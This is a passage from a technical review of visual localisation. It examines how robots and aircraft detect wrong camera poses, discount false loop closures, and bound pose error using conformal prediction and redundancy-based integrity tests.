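Outdoors, the filter greatly reduced the mean error but slightly increased the median, as expected if it prevents a few very large errors. It returns a pose for every image, so it discards no matches outright. The researchers chose several of its settings using these same three collections, so its performance in a new environment is untested.

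A simplified example shows how many misleading images it takes for a filter to favour the wrong place. Suppose the filter gives the correct place, A, a probability of 95% and a lookalike, B, 5%, and the next image fits B three times as well as A. The odds go from 95:5 to 95:15, so A still has 86%. After a second such image A has 68%, and after a third 41%. This calculation treats the three images as independent evidence, but three pictures of one misleading door are closer to a single piece of evidence, so a filter that counts them separately will switch to the wrong place too soon.

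If all of a filter's position estimates are in the wrong corridor, the system takes its reference images from that corridor, and images of the correct one never reach the 3D model. Some earlier filters include an explicit "off the map" state, which lets them stop relying on the map when the robot leaves the known route.

### Discounting loop closures in the map

A system that builds a map can postpone the decision. It adds a doubtful loop closure with a weight and lets the other measurements determine how much the closure counts. One common rule sets the weight to

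w = (c² / (c² + r²))²,

where r is the disagreement between the closure and the current map, and c is a tolerance. The software computes the map, updates the weights, and repeats.

In the earlier example, a false closure at full weight shrank a 200-metre corridor to about 1 metre. With c = 1 metre, the 200-metre disagreement gives the closure a weight of less than a billionth, so the corridor keeps its length.

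A true loop closure can recover from a low initial weight. Suppose a robot drives a 200-metre loop and accumulates 2 metres of drift. The closure starts with a weight of 0.04, which is enough to reduce the disagreement to 22 centimetres. This smaller disagreement raises the weight to 0.91, and the next round removes nearly all of the remaining drift.

After a 2-kilometre loop with the same rate of drift, the disagreement is 20 metres. The initial weight is about 0.000006, too small to correct the map, so the software effectively discards a correct match. Starting with a weight from another detector could help, and Yanko and Shavit suggest using match-level uncertainty to prioritise closures, though they didn't test it in a mapping system. A tolerance of 5 metres would also keep the correct closure, but the software would then accept a false closure with the same 20-metre disagreement.

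## How can a system detect a wrong pose?

A system can recognise the right street and still compute a wrong pose. Two checks are standard for poses computed from point matches. The first is the inlier count, which is the number of matches that agree with the pose. The second is the reprojection error. To measure it, the system uses the estimated pose to project each matched 3D point into the query image, then takes the distance in pixels to the matching image point.

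The two checks overlap because RANSAC counts a match as an inlier only if its reprojection error is small. The inliers' average error is therefore small whether the pose is right or wrong.

### A wrong pose that fits

In the earlier façade example, 400 wrongly matched window corners all fitted a pose 3 metres off. If the camera is 10 metres from the wall and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 1 centimetre of wall covers 1 pixel. If the builders placed the windows to within a centimetre, the wrong pose reprojects all the points to within about a pixel of the detected corners, while the correct pose reprojects them 300 pixels away.

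An error estimate based on the fit doesn't help detect a wrong pose either. With 400 points and errors of 1 pixel each, the standard error of the average is 1/√400 = 0.05 pixels. If the orientation is known, this gives a sideways uncertainty of half a millimetre, even though the pose is 3 metres off.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Learned 3D Models Add to Localization from Posed References?*, used a check of this kind on poses computed from two reference images. It accepts a pose if five times the estimated standard deviation of the position is below the tolerance. At the Cambridge sites, where a correct pose had to be within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, the check rejected 23% of queries and accepted wrong poses for another 28%. More than a third of the accepted poses were therefore wrong, though some of the wrong ones may have been only 30 centimetres off.

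In *Recovering from Pose-Selection Failures in Repeated Visual Localization*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) looked at larger errors, of more than 5 metres or 10 degrees, on one floor of Gangnam Station in Seoul. Their system computed several candidate poses per query and chose the one with the most inliers. It failed on 420 of 2,620 queries, and in half of those failures it had computed a correct candidate but chosen a wrong one.

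### Where the inliers are

*Can You Trust Your Pose?* (Ferranti, Li and colleagues, 2020) made detecting wrong poses a separate task, in which each finished pose gets a score that is comparable across queries. Its opening example is an indoor photograph whose pose had 1,247 inliers but a position error of 13.6 metres. Most of the inliers lay on a ceiling with a repeating pattern. In the paper's indoor test images, poses with more than 2,000 inliers were probably correct, but most correct poses and most incorrect ones had fewer than 1,000.

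Their score also uses coverage, the share of the picture that has an inlier nearby. "Nearby" means inside a rectangle with sides one fifteenth of the picture's. The score is

γ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))),

where x₁ is the inlier count and x₂ and x₃ are the coverage of the query and the reference image. Logistic regression fits b and the weights to poses already labelled right or wrong.

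On 99 test queries, the score achieved an AUC-PR of 91%, compared with 87% for the inlier count alone. Coverage helps when the inliers sit on one small object. In one case, the original system matched a chair to another chair elsewhere and put the camera 32 metres away, with inliers covering 6% of the picture. The score would probably miss a wrong match on a repeated façade that fills the picture, because the coverage would be high.

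The original system checked each estimated pose by rendering the 3D model from that pose and comparing the result with the query. This helped it choose between candidate poses for one query. But when Ferranti and colleagues added this check to their score, the score got worse at comparing the final poses of different queries.

### Noise and ignorance

A pose estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If two landings of a staircase look identical, a photograph of one fits two poses a floor apart, and more training photographs wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. A sharp photograph of a side street may fit only one pose, but a network trained only on the main street has no basis for finding it. Training on images of the side street would help.

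Distribution shift makes images unfamiliar but doesn't by itself make them ambiguous, so only epistemic uncertainty should rise. A night photograph can also be noisy, which raises aleatoric uncertainty too. Training a pose-regression network to predict the size of its own errors is therefore not enough. The network learns how large its errors are on the main street, where it was trained, but nothing in that training makes it predict a large error on the side street.

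### A likelihood for pose regression

Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*, estimate both kinds with one model, a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder network maps a pose to a normal distribution over points on a plane. Its decoder network takes one point z from that plane, together with features of the image, and outputs a pose. The two networks are trained to reproduce the input pose while keeping the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

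To localise a query, the system draws points from the standard normal distribution and decodes each one, together with the query image, into a pose. For a photograph of the staircase, some points should give poses on one landing and some on the other. This spread captures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

For the epistemic part, the system takes a predicted pose y and sends it round again. The encoder turns y into a cloud q(z | y). The system draws M points from the cloud, decodes each with the same image, and checks how closely the results match y:

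log p(y | image) ≈ log [ (1/M) Σ p(y | zⱼ, image) · p(zⱼ) / q(zⱼ | y) ].

The first factor is large when the decoder reproduces y. The ratio corrects for drawing the points from the cloud instead of the standard normal distribution. Training made the two networks consistent with each other only on images and poses like those in the training data, so for an unfamiliar image the decoder should fail to reproduce y and the likelihood should be low.

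Zangeneh and colleagues trained the model on one daytime recording from the KTH campus and tested it on another with a partly overlapping route and clearly different lighting. The median position error was 24 metres, even though they scored only the 10% of sampled poses closest to the true pose. The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 if ranking the queries by either measure gives the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

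| Source of the uncertainty score | Position | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from the autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to training images and poses | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Repeated runs with random pixels removed | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Repeated runs with random network units removed | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The score rose with the error at first and then stopped responding to it. Without the queries whose error exceeded 50 metres, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.67, but a system in use can't leave those queries out. If the score levels off at a high value, a threshold could still reject their poses. The published results are only correlations, so they don't show how many right and wrong poses a threshold would accept. The route and the light also changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

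Results varied a lot between scenes. The averages over 18 scenes were 0.45 for position and 0.35 for orientation. At King's College in Cambridge, the likelihood was useless (0.06 and −0.17). Removing random network units, the worst method at KTH, gave 0.64 and 0.76 there.

### What a feed-forward model's confidence covers

VGGT and similar models output a confidence for every pixel. The training loss multiplies each predicted point's error by its confidence c and subtracts α log c, where α is a constant. This loss is lowest when c equals α divided by the expected error, so a high confidence means that the point is probably accurate. It doesn't train the model to estimate the error in the camera poses. A model can get the shape of each end of a building right and still get the relative pose of the two cameras viewing them wrong.

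The model in *R³* (2026) is an exception because it outputs separate confidences for the rotation and translation between each pair of images. For models without such an output, one can alter the input slightly and measure how much the estimated poses change. *ReVar3R* (2026) tested this with five altered versions of each image set. For VGGT, the spread of the estimated camera positions was a weak predictor of their errors on the 7-Scenes and ETH3D datasets.

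### Reading failure from the features

Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, looked for signs of failure inside the network. They ran VGGT on 903 HardMatch pairs, which have about 11 hand-marked point pairs each but no true camera poses. If the marked points missed the lines on which the predicted cameras place them by a median of more than 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width, the pair counted as a failure. VGGT failed on 35% of pairs. (These lines don't depend on the distance between the cameras, so a pose with the right direction and the wrong number of metres would pass.)

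The detector is a linear probe. It averages VGGT's internal features over both images, reduces them to 128 numbers, and converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability of failure. VGGT stays unchanged. Srinivasan and Nordström always tested the probe on image categories excluded from its training data.

They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success. Guessing gives 50%. The probe reached 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's confidence in its 3D points and 77.7% for a classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs. The next table is calculated from their precision figures, at thresholds where each detector rejects about 350 pairs.

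| Detector | Failures missed | Good poses rejected | Failures among accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| VGGT's confidence | 32% | 23% | 18% |

The gap between the probe and confidence is widest, and matters most, among the half of the pairs with the highest confidence. Of these pairs, 12% still failed, and the probe reached 90% on them, compared with 70% for confidence. For one pair, an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, VGGT's confidence was higher than for 74% of all pairs, yet the marked points missed their lines by 141 pixels. The probe gave this pair an 83% chance of failure.

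The signal appears only after the network has combined the two images. Probes on the layers that process each image separately never exceeded 65%, so difficulty is hard to predict from one image. A second model, π³, showed the same pattern: the probe scored 92% and the model's own confidence scored 62%.

### Disagreement between orderings

A model's estimate of the pose between two images shouldn't depend on the order in which it receives the images, but VGGT's does. *GeoCond* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) uses this inconsistency as a training signal that needs no true poses. It runs VGGT on the same images in six random orders and averages the angles between each pair of estimated directions of movement. If three orders gave directions of 10, 12 and 50 degrees, the differences would be 2, 38 and 40 degrees, and the average about 27.

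A small network then learns to predict this disagreement from a single run. Its main inputs are seven numbers. Four describe the predicted geometry: overlap, distance between the cameras, rotation, and parallax (the angle between the two cameras' lines of sight to the same point). Two measure how much VGGT corrected its pose estimate before its final output, and the last is VGGT's average confidence.

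Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluate the ranking by removing the most uncertain pairs step by step and tracking the average error of the rest. AUSE measures the gap between this curve and the one obtained by removing the pairs with the largest true errors first, so 0 is perfect. On outdoor scenes left out of training, GeoCond scored 0.20, VGGT's confidence scored 0.32, and the six orderings themselves scored 0.16. With a conformal threshold set so that at most 10% of the kept poses were wrong by more than 30 degrees, GeoCond kept 64% of the pairs and VGGT's confidence kept 36%.

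Errors grow sharply when parallax or overlap is low, which fits the paper's argument that geometry governs these failures. But most of the ranking comes from how unsettled VGGT's own estimate was. The three inputs that measure this scored 0.25 on their own (lower is better), while the four geometric inputs scored 0.36, no better than VGGT's confidence.

VGGT could easily make the same mistake in every order when buildings look alike, which would leave no disagreement to learn from. Neither GeoCond's tests nor the HardMatch pairs include images from two different places, so they don't show whether either detector would catch the model predicting an overlap that doesn't exist.

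### When the errors change

A detector fitted to past errors may fail when a new shift produces a different kind of error. Ferranti and colleagues trained their score on indoor data and tested it on the Cambridge sites with a different localisation method. The score's overall AUC-PR was 95%, compared with 94% for the inlier count, but it did worse than the inlier count at one of the five sites.

In later, harder tests, Kim, Kang and Kim refitted the score on one floor of Gangnam Station and used it elsewhere to choose between candidate poses. The table compares the poses chosen using the score with those chosen using the inlier count.

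| Test | Wrong poses corrected | Correct poses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Another floor of the station | 115 | 3 |
| 360Loc, at night | 48 | 15 |
| Hyundai department store | 14 | 19 |
| The same store, poses from MASt3R | 21 | 1,532 |

In the last row, the score lost most of the 1,686 poses that had been correct. Its weights suit one matcher's inlier counts, and MASt3R's dense matching probably produces counts in a very different range.

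GeoCond's uncertainty score carried over well from indoor to outdoor scenes. When trained only indoors, it scored 0.21 outdoors (lower is better), almost as good as with outdoor training. But when applied to DUSt3R without retraining, it scored 0.46, far worse than DUSt3R's own confidence at 0.18.

A second output of GeoCond predicts whether a pose would improve with bundle adjustment, which shifts cameras and points together to reduce reprojection errors. Unlike the uncertainty score, this output is trained on true poses. After indoor training, it selected 70% of outdoor pairs for adjustment, and pose accuracy (AUC@30°) fell from 60% to 46%.

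How well the VGGT probe worked depended on the kind of error. Without retraining, it detected rotation errors above 15 degrees in landmark photographs with a ROC-AUC of 97.5%, compared with 90.6% for VGGT's confidence, though there were only 22 such errors. Indoors, on ScanNet, most failures were errors in the estimated direction of movement between cameras that were close together, and the probe's ROC-AUC was 44%, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on ScanNet reached 91%, so the features did contain the information needed to detect these failures.

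Some of these indoor failures would hardly matter for localisation. If two cameras are 10 centimetres apart, a direction error of 15 degrees misplaces one of them by less than 3 centimetres.

Zangeneh and colleagues' likelihood avoids part of the problem because it is learned from the training images and poses rather than from past errors. Choosing a threshold for it would still require examples of right and wrong poses, and their KTH test didn't include that step.

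Evidence from outside the current image can also help. Kim, Kang and Kim forecast the camera's position from its last five estimates, leaving out one estimate at a time in case it was wrong. Their system rejects the pose with the most inliers only if another candidate's distance from every well-fitting forecast is at most about 5% of that pose's distance. With a threshold chosen on one station floor, this increased the number of correct poses in all twelve main tests. In the department store with MASt3R, it corrected 8 poses and made no correct pose wrong.

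On LaMAR, a separate dataset, the method corrected 16 poses and lost 12. It also needs recent pose estimates. When Kim, Kang and Kim withheld the ten estimates before each query, it corrected 5 poses and lost 17, because the forecasts treated the query as one step after the last available estimate. When the forecasts used timestamps instead, the method corrected 9 and lost 4.

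## Can pose error be bounded with a stated probability?

The detectors described so far rank poses by how doubtful they are. A delivery robot on a 1.2-metre-wide pavement would gain more from a bound on its position error, such as at most 40 centimetres with 90% probability. Conformal prediction computes such bounds from past errors without assuming a particular error distribution.

### Ranking past errors

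The system first localises L images whose true poses are known, which form the calibration set, and sorts the position errors from smallest to largest. If the bound may fail with probability δ, it is the error with rank

⌈(1 − δ)(L + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For L = 99 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest error.

The reason is that if nothing sets the next image apart from the 99 calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it is among the ten largest of the 100, which happens 10% of the time. The argument also holds for an inaccurate network, but the bound is larger.

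A bound based on L errors, one per image, can guarantee a failure rate no lower than 1/(L + 1). With 99 errors, the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is therefore at most 99%. Protection levels for aircraft work with failure rates on the scale of one in ten million, which would require about ten million images.

The condition that nothing sets the new image apart is called exchangeability. Errors are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Errors on independent images taken in the same conditions are exchangeable, but Yang and Pavone (2023) point out in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* that those on the frames of a single video typically aren't. Ninety-nine frames from three seconds of video show nearly the same view, so their errors say little about errors on the rest of the street.

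Coverage is the share of errors that stay within the bound. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all the images the system may receive and all the calibration sets it might have used. The true coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for sets of 99 images and about 1 point for sets of 999.

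### What the average hides

In this invented example, a single bound covers exactly 90% of 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Number | Within the bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, driving straight | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Day, sharp turns | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Night | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The bound meets its target overall, yet it fails on nearly half of the sharp turns.

Ideally, the bound would hold with 90% probability for each individual image. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a paper on predicting robot motion, cites a proof that no finite calibration set can guarantee this unless the bound is so wide that it allows every possible answer. As a compromise, the paper divides the inputs into groups and calibrates each one separately, so that each group has its own 90% guarantee. If night and day were separate groups,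 night queries would get a larger bound than daytime ones.

For a 90% bound, though, each group needs at least nine calibration images, and with only nine or ten the bound is the largest error among them. The system must also identify which group a query belongs to, which is easy for night images but harder for streets that look like another street.

Researchers can at least measure how often an error bound holds under each test condition. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for sunny, night and snowy drives, using bounds meant to contain the error 68.3%, 95.4% and 99.7% of the time.

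### From image points to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone applied conformal prediction to points in the image and used geometry to turn the result into a bound on the pose of an object relative to the camera. The same geometry gives the pose of a camera relative to a mapped building.

A network outputs a heat map for each keypoint on the object, assigning a probability to every pixel. The keypoint's score is the distance between its true position and the most probable pixel, multiplied by that pixel's probability, so an error of a given size scores higher when the network assigns the wrong pixel a higher probability. The image's score is the highest of its keypoint scores.

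The conformal rule turns the calibration scores into a single limit q. In a new image, each keypoint gets a circle of radius q/p around its most probable pixel, where p is that pixel's probability. If q = 0.5, the radius is 10 pixels for a keypoint with p = 0.05 and 50 pixels for one with p = 0.01.

Since each image has only one score, there is at least a 90% probability that all its circles contain their true keypoints. Calibrating each keypoint separately would give a much weaker guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2025) calculates that ten 90% regions would all contain their true keypoints only 35% of the time if the errors were independent, and that in the worst case there is no guarantee. The worst-keypoint score already avoids this problem, although the paper presents the calculation as a correction to Yang and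 Pavone.

The program next finds the set of all poses that would project every 3D keypoint into its circle. If the circles contain the true keypoints, this set contains the true pose, so the probability that it does is also at least 90%. The program then looks for the pose in the set whose rotation is farthest from its own estimate, and separately for the pose whose position is farthest. These two distances are the worst-case errors.

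Finding the farthest pose exactly is difficult, so the program solves an easier problem whose answer is never smaller than the true maximum distance. This took about 8 seconds per image. A cruder version took 0.1 seconds, but its rotation bounds at the 90% level were never below 100 degrees.

Yang and Pavone tested the method on 1,214 images of eight objects on a table, using 200 of them for calibration. With targets of 90% and 60%, the percentage of images in which the pose set contained the true pose was generally within 5 points of the target. The test images included the 200 used for calibration, but these were only a sixth of the total. If coverage at the 90% target had been 85% on the other images, including the calibration images would have raised the result by less than a point.

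The bounds were reasonably tight for most images, but some allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees, the largest possible. Most of these were for an egg box that looks the same from two sides. Its ground-truth poses were probably labelled inconsistently, and its circles had to be about ten times as large as those of the other objects to cover those labels.

The images also suited the method unusually well, because the photographers had divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and taken at most one picture from each. The images from a robot's calibration drive are much more like frames from a single video.

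The worst-case position error is a single distance, so it does not show the direction of the uncertainty. Suppose two points 1 metre apart are 10 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. They appear 100 pixels apart in the image. If each may be off by 10 pixels, the true separation is between 80 and 120 pixels, and the points are between 8.3 and 12.5 metres away. The same 10 pixels cause a sideways error of only about 10 centimetres, but a single distance that covers the depth error must allow 2.5 metres in every direction.

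Shaikewitz and colleagues therefore compute an ellipsoid, which can be long in depth and narrow sideways. They report much smaller position bounds than earlier methods and similar orientation bounds. But their method doesn't capture the ambiguity of symmetric objects. The equivalent in localisation is a building with two identical fronts.

### Intervals for pose regression

Pose regression doesn't use keypoints, so the bounds have to be placed on the pose itself. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2023) tried four ways of doing this in *Lightweight, Uncertainty-Aware Conformalized Visual Odometry*, mostly with PoseNet as the underlying network.

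The simplest conformal method predicts a lower and an upper limit for each of the six pose numbers and then corrects them. The score is the distance by which the interval misses the true value. If the predicted interval for one coordinate is 2.0 to 3.0 metres and the true value is 3.2, the score is 0.2. If the true value is inside the interval, the score is negative. When the conformal rule gives a correction of 0.2, the system extends every interval by 0.2 metres at both ends. The intervals still differ in length from image to image because the predicted limits differ.

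Combining the intervals for the six pose values gives a box. If each interval has 90% coverage, the box is guaranteed only 40% coverage of the whole pose, or 53% if the six errors are independent. Even with this low coverage, Stutts and colleagues found the boxes too large to be useful in most cases, because the boxes don't account for how the six errors are related.

A second version divides each axis into sections and returns every section that is probable enough. The sections don't have to be adjacent, so a photograph of one of two identical landings could give two short intervals a floor apart instead of one long interval covering both. *Conformalized Multimodal Uncertainty Regression and Reasoning* (2023) uses the same approach on drives from the KITTI dataset.

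The version that Stutts and colleagues prefer trains one network to predict the pose and its limits together. Its intervals widened in poor light and when the researchers added noise to the images. But this version adjusts its coverage on batches of training images instead of a held-out calibration set. Networks usually make smaller errors on images they were trained on, so the counting argument doesn't apply, and the published results don't include measured coverage as a substitute.

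### Cameras worn in a kitchen

*Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (Pathak and Seifi, 2026) tests three methods of predicting a body-worn camera's pose 10, 20 or 30 frames ahead. The test data come from twelve people in EPIC-Fields, a set of recordings made by people working in kitchens. One method assumes that the camera keeps moving at the same speed, and the other two use LightGlue and a depth network.

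The error score combines rotation and position:

d = √(W_R θ² + W_T ‖t − t̂‖²),

where θ is the angle between the true and predicted orientations, t and t̂ are the two positions, and W_R and W_T are fixed weights. The alternative is to subtract one rotation matrix from the other and measure the size of the difference, which is 2√2 sin(θ/2). This understates large rotations. Going from 90 to 180 degrees doubles the angle but increases the matrix difference by only 41%.

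In Pathak and Seifi's tests, a fixed error bound covered about 90% of frames overall but only about 60% of the hardest quarter. They found a shortfall in all 108 combinations of person, predictor and time step, and call it a fundamental property of using one threshold. But the shortfall follows largely from their definition of the hardest quarter as the frames with the largest errors. If fewer than a quarter of all frames exceed the bound, all of those frames fall in the hardest quarter. If 10% exceed it, coverage there is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 60%, whatever the predictor. Grouping the frames by something measured beforehand, such as head speed, would be a fairer test.

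Pathak and Seifi calibrated on the first half of each person's recordings and tested on the second half. With the constant-speed predictor at 30 frames, coverage in the hardest quarter was 24% for one person and 86% for another. The same arithmetic gives overall coverage of about 81% and 96%. A bound set on a person's earlier recordings could therefore miss its target by 9 points on later ones, which suggests that the two halves weren't exchangeable.

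It also weakens one argument for the rotation-aware score. When Pathak and Seifi calibrated on one person and tested on two others, LightGlue's coverage of the hardest quarter of frames was 87% with this score and 70% with the matrix difference, which correspond to overall coverage of about 97% and 93%. The rotation-aware bound was more conservative overall, so its higher coverage of hard frames doesn't show that it handles them better.

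To adapt the bound to each frame, a network predicts the frame's difficulty, σ. The system divides each calibration error by its frame's σ, applies the conformal rule to the results to get a limit, and multiplies that limit by the new frame's σ. If the limit is 2, a frame with σ = 0.1 gets a bound of 0.2, and a frame with σ = 0.5 gets a bound of 1. One network learns to predict difficulty from the images in one person's recordings. A second network learns to reproduce those predictions from 20 numbers describing recent camera movement, so the system can set the bound without images.

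Pathak and Seifi tested this on people whose recordings they had used for neither training nor calibration.

| Calibration person and time step | Fixed bound, all frames | Fixed bound, hardest quarter | Adaptive bound, all frames | Adaptive bound, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P06, 10 frames | 93.8% | 75.1% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| P06, 30 frames | 93.2% | 72.8% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| P10, 10 frames | 93.9% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
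| P10, 30 frames | 94.5% | 78.0% | 94.5% | 87.9% |

Adaptation nearly removes the gap without raising overall coverage, so the predicted difficulty must track the real errors. The definition of the hardest quarter doesn't guarantee this result. But Pathak and Seifi don't report how large the bounds are, so it's unknown how much larger they had to become to achieve the improvement. They also tested adaptation only with the constant-speed predictor, whose errors depend directly on the movement that the second network receives as input. Errors caused by a lookalike kitchen would not show up in those 20 numbers.

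### Regions for a whole map

A robot that builds a map must also account for errors in the map. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these errors in robots that measure 3D points with stereo cameras, depth cameras or laser scanners. It represents each uncertainty as a polytope, a region with flat faces, because a computer can describe one with a list of linear inequalities.

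In one dimension, the polytopes are intervals. Suppose a robot's position is certain to within 10 centimetres, and it measures the distance to a new point to within 5. The point's position is certain to within 15 centimetres. If the robot drives on and localises itself from that point alone, again measuring to within 5 centimetres, its position is certain to within 20. The intervals keep growing until the robot observes a point that it mapped early on, when its position was more certain.

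In three dimensions, the regions must also cover rotations, and their exact shapes are too complicated to compute, so the method uses simpler regions that enclose them. If the regions for the measured points contain the true values, so do all the regions computed from them. A method whose regions lie inside the exact ones loses this guarantee. In six simulated trials, the regions from one such method, CLOSURE, contained between 10% and 87% of the possible poses, while those from Zeng and colleagues' method contained all of them.

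The regions can also reveal a false loop closure. If the robot must be between 9.8 and 10.2 metres along a corridor and a loop closure puts it between 3.0 and 3.2, the intervals do not overlap, so the system can reject the closure. But if the lookalike place is inside the current region, the false closure shrinks the region around the wrong position, and the region may no longer contain the true one.

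Conformal prediction supplies the regions for the measured points. In rendered indoor scenes, Zeng and colleagues calibrated these regions at 99% on three random camera paths, and the regions for a new path enclosed the true positions well. But they used the true camera movement to remove wrong matches, and a robot in use doesn't have that information.

The 99% also applies to each point separately. With 15 points per pair of frames, the probability that all the regions contain their true points is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. For 20 such pairs, or 300 points, there is no guarantee, and the probability would be 5% if the errors were independent. Actual coverage is probably much better because the enclosing regions are larger than necessary, but this improvement is not guaranteed.

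The regions grew quickly without loop closures, and the calculations were slow. With 19 points per frame, adding points to the map took 9.3 seconds and correcting the map after a loop closure took about 30 seconds per frame. Zeng and colleagues consider the current version suitable for offline mapping.

### When conditions change

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, so a bound calibrated by day has no stated probability at night. If daytime errors follow an exponential distribution and darkness triples each error, a bound that covers 90% of errors by day covers 54% at night. Calibrating on more daytime images would estimate the daytime bound more precisely but would not restore 90% coverage at night.

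The Aachen photographs show the same effect in real data. One method's poses fell outside the limit of 5 metres and 10 degrees almost six times as often at night as by day.

Recalibrating on night queries restores the stated probability, but the new bound may be too large to be useful. If a system picks the wrong street for 15% of night queries, a bound that holds for 90% of them must cover some of those errors, so it could be hundreds of metres. The bound will be small only if the system first rejects most of its wrong matches. Calibration must also include this rejection step, because accepted poses have different errors from rejected ones.

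Reweighting can help when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a calibration set has 90 daytime and 10 night images, every night error is larger than every daytime error, and half of the queries after deployment are taken at night. The ordinary rule uses the 91st smallest error as the bound, which is the smallest night error. This bound covers all daytime queries but only about 1 in 11 night queries, so it covers about 55% of queries overall.

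Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration image by its condition's share of the images in use divided by that condition's share of the calibration set. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. The method then adds up the weights in order of increasing error, counting the new image's own weight as an infinite error, and takes as its bound the error at which the sum reaches 90% of the total. Here, the bound is the ninth smallest night error. It covers about 9 in 11 night queries, so overall coverage is 91%.

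This requires some calibration images from the new condition, because no weight can make up for having none. The weights must also be correct, though unlabelled images from actual use are enough to estimate them. A night image must also still lead to the same errors as it did during calibration, which won't be true if, for example, builders have since demolished half the street.

Adaptive conformal inference drops these assumptions and adjusts the permitted failure rate after every pose:

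new δ = old δ + γ(target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δ by 0.009, which makes the next bound larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one pose in ten is a miss. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% however the conditions change. From a starting value of 0.1, it is certain to be within about 9 points of the target after 1,000 poses and within 1 point after 10,000.

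That long-run average allows many misses in a row. If a robot with 99 calibration errors enters a dark tunnel and every pose is wrong, δ takes eleven misses to fall to 0.001, where the rule gives an infinite bound. The system can count a miss only if it learns the true pose shortly after making its estimate. A robot might get the true pose when satellite reception returns, but it wouldn't need the camera to localise itself if it always had the true pose.

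## How do redundancy checks bound errors in camera-guided landing?

Conformal bounds would need millions of calibration images to reach the failure rates aviation requires, so aviation engineers instead make assumptions about how measurements fail and use extra measurements to detect most of the failures. Researchers at Stanford and Airbus are now applying this approach to aircraft that locate themselves by camera during landing.

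Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* that a camera can complement satellite positioning and the ground-based radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway, because it depends directly on neither. In these camera-guided systems, a network predicts the pixel position of each runway corner, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. A perspective-n-point solver then computes the pose from these pixels and the corners' surveyed positions, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates. Point matching works the same way, but with hundreds of points instead of four.

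### When surplus measurements disagree

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) comes from satellite navigation. A receiver estimates its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. It must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so six satellites give it two more measurements than it needs. If one satellite's clock jumps, no position fits all six distances, so the receiver can detect the fault.

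Suppose two instruments measure an aircraft's height, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and they read 100 and 106 metres. The least-squares estimate is 103 metres. The residuals are −3 and 3, and their squares add up to 18. If both instruments were working, this sum would exceed 10.8 only once in 1,000 times, so one of them is probably faulty.

Four runway corners give eight pixel coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, which again leaves two surplus measurements. To derive the test, divide each pixel error by its predicted standard deviation. If the predictions are right and the errors independent, the result is eight standard normal numbers, or one random point in eight-dimensional space. Changing the pose moves the projected corners in six directions of that space, so the solver cancels the part of the error that lies in those directions. Two components, a and b, remain. The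 test statistic is

T = a² + b²,

which follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that T exceeds t is exp(−t/2), so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 gives a threshold of −2 ln(0.001), or about 13.8.

In matrix form, the weighted measurements are z = Hx + v + f, where x is a small change of pose, H gives its effect on the pixels, v is noise and f is a fault. The residual is

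r = (I − HH†)(v + f), with H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ,

and T is its squared length. The matrix I − HH† removes everything that a change of pose could have produced, including any part of the fault that looks like one.

With only four corners, the test can't identify which one is wrong, because removing any one of them leaves six measurements for six unknowns, which normally fit exactly. The system therefore has to reject the whole image.

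### The 2025 runway system

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a landing system around this test. A standard convolutional network produces a coarse heat map for each corner. The system converts the map into probabilities and uses them to compute a weighted average of the cell positions. If cells centred on pixels 96 and 128 get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the predicted coordinate is 104, so the prediction can be much finer than the grid. Another layer predicts the standard deviations.

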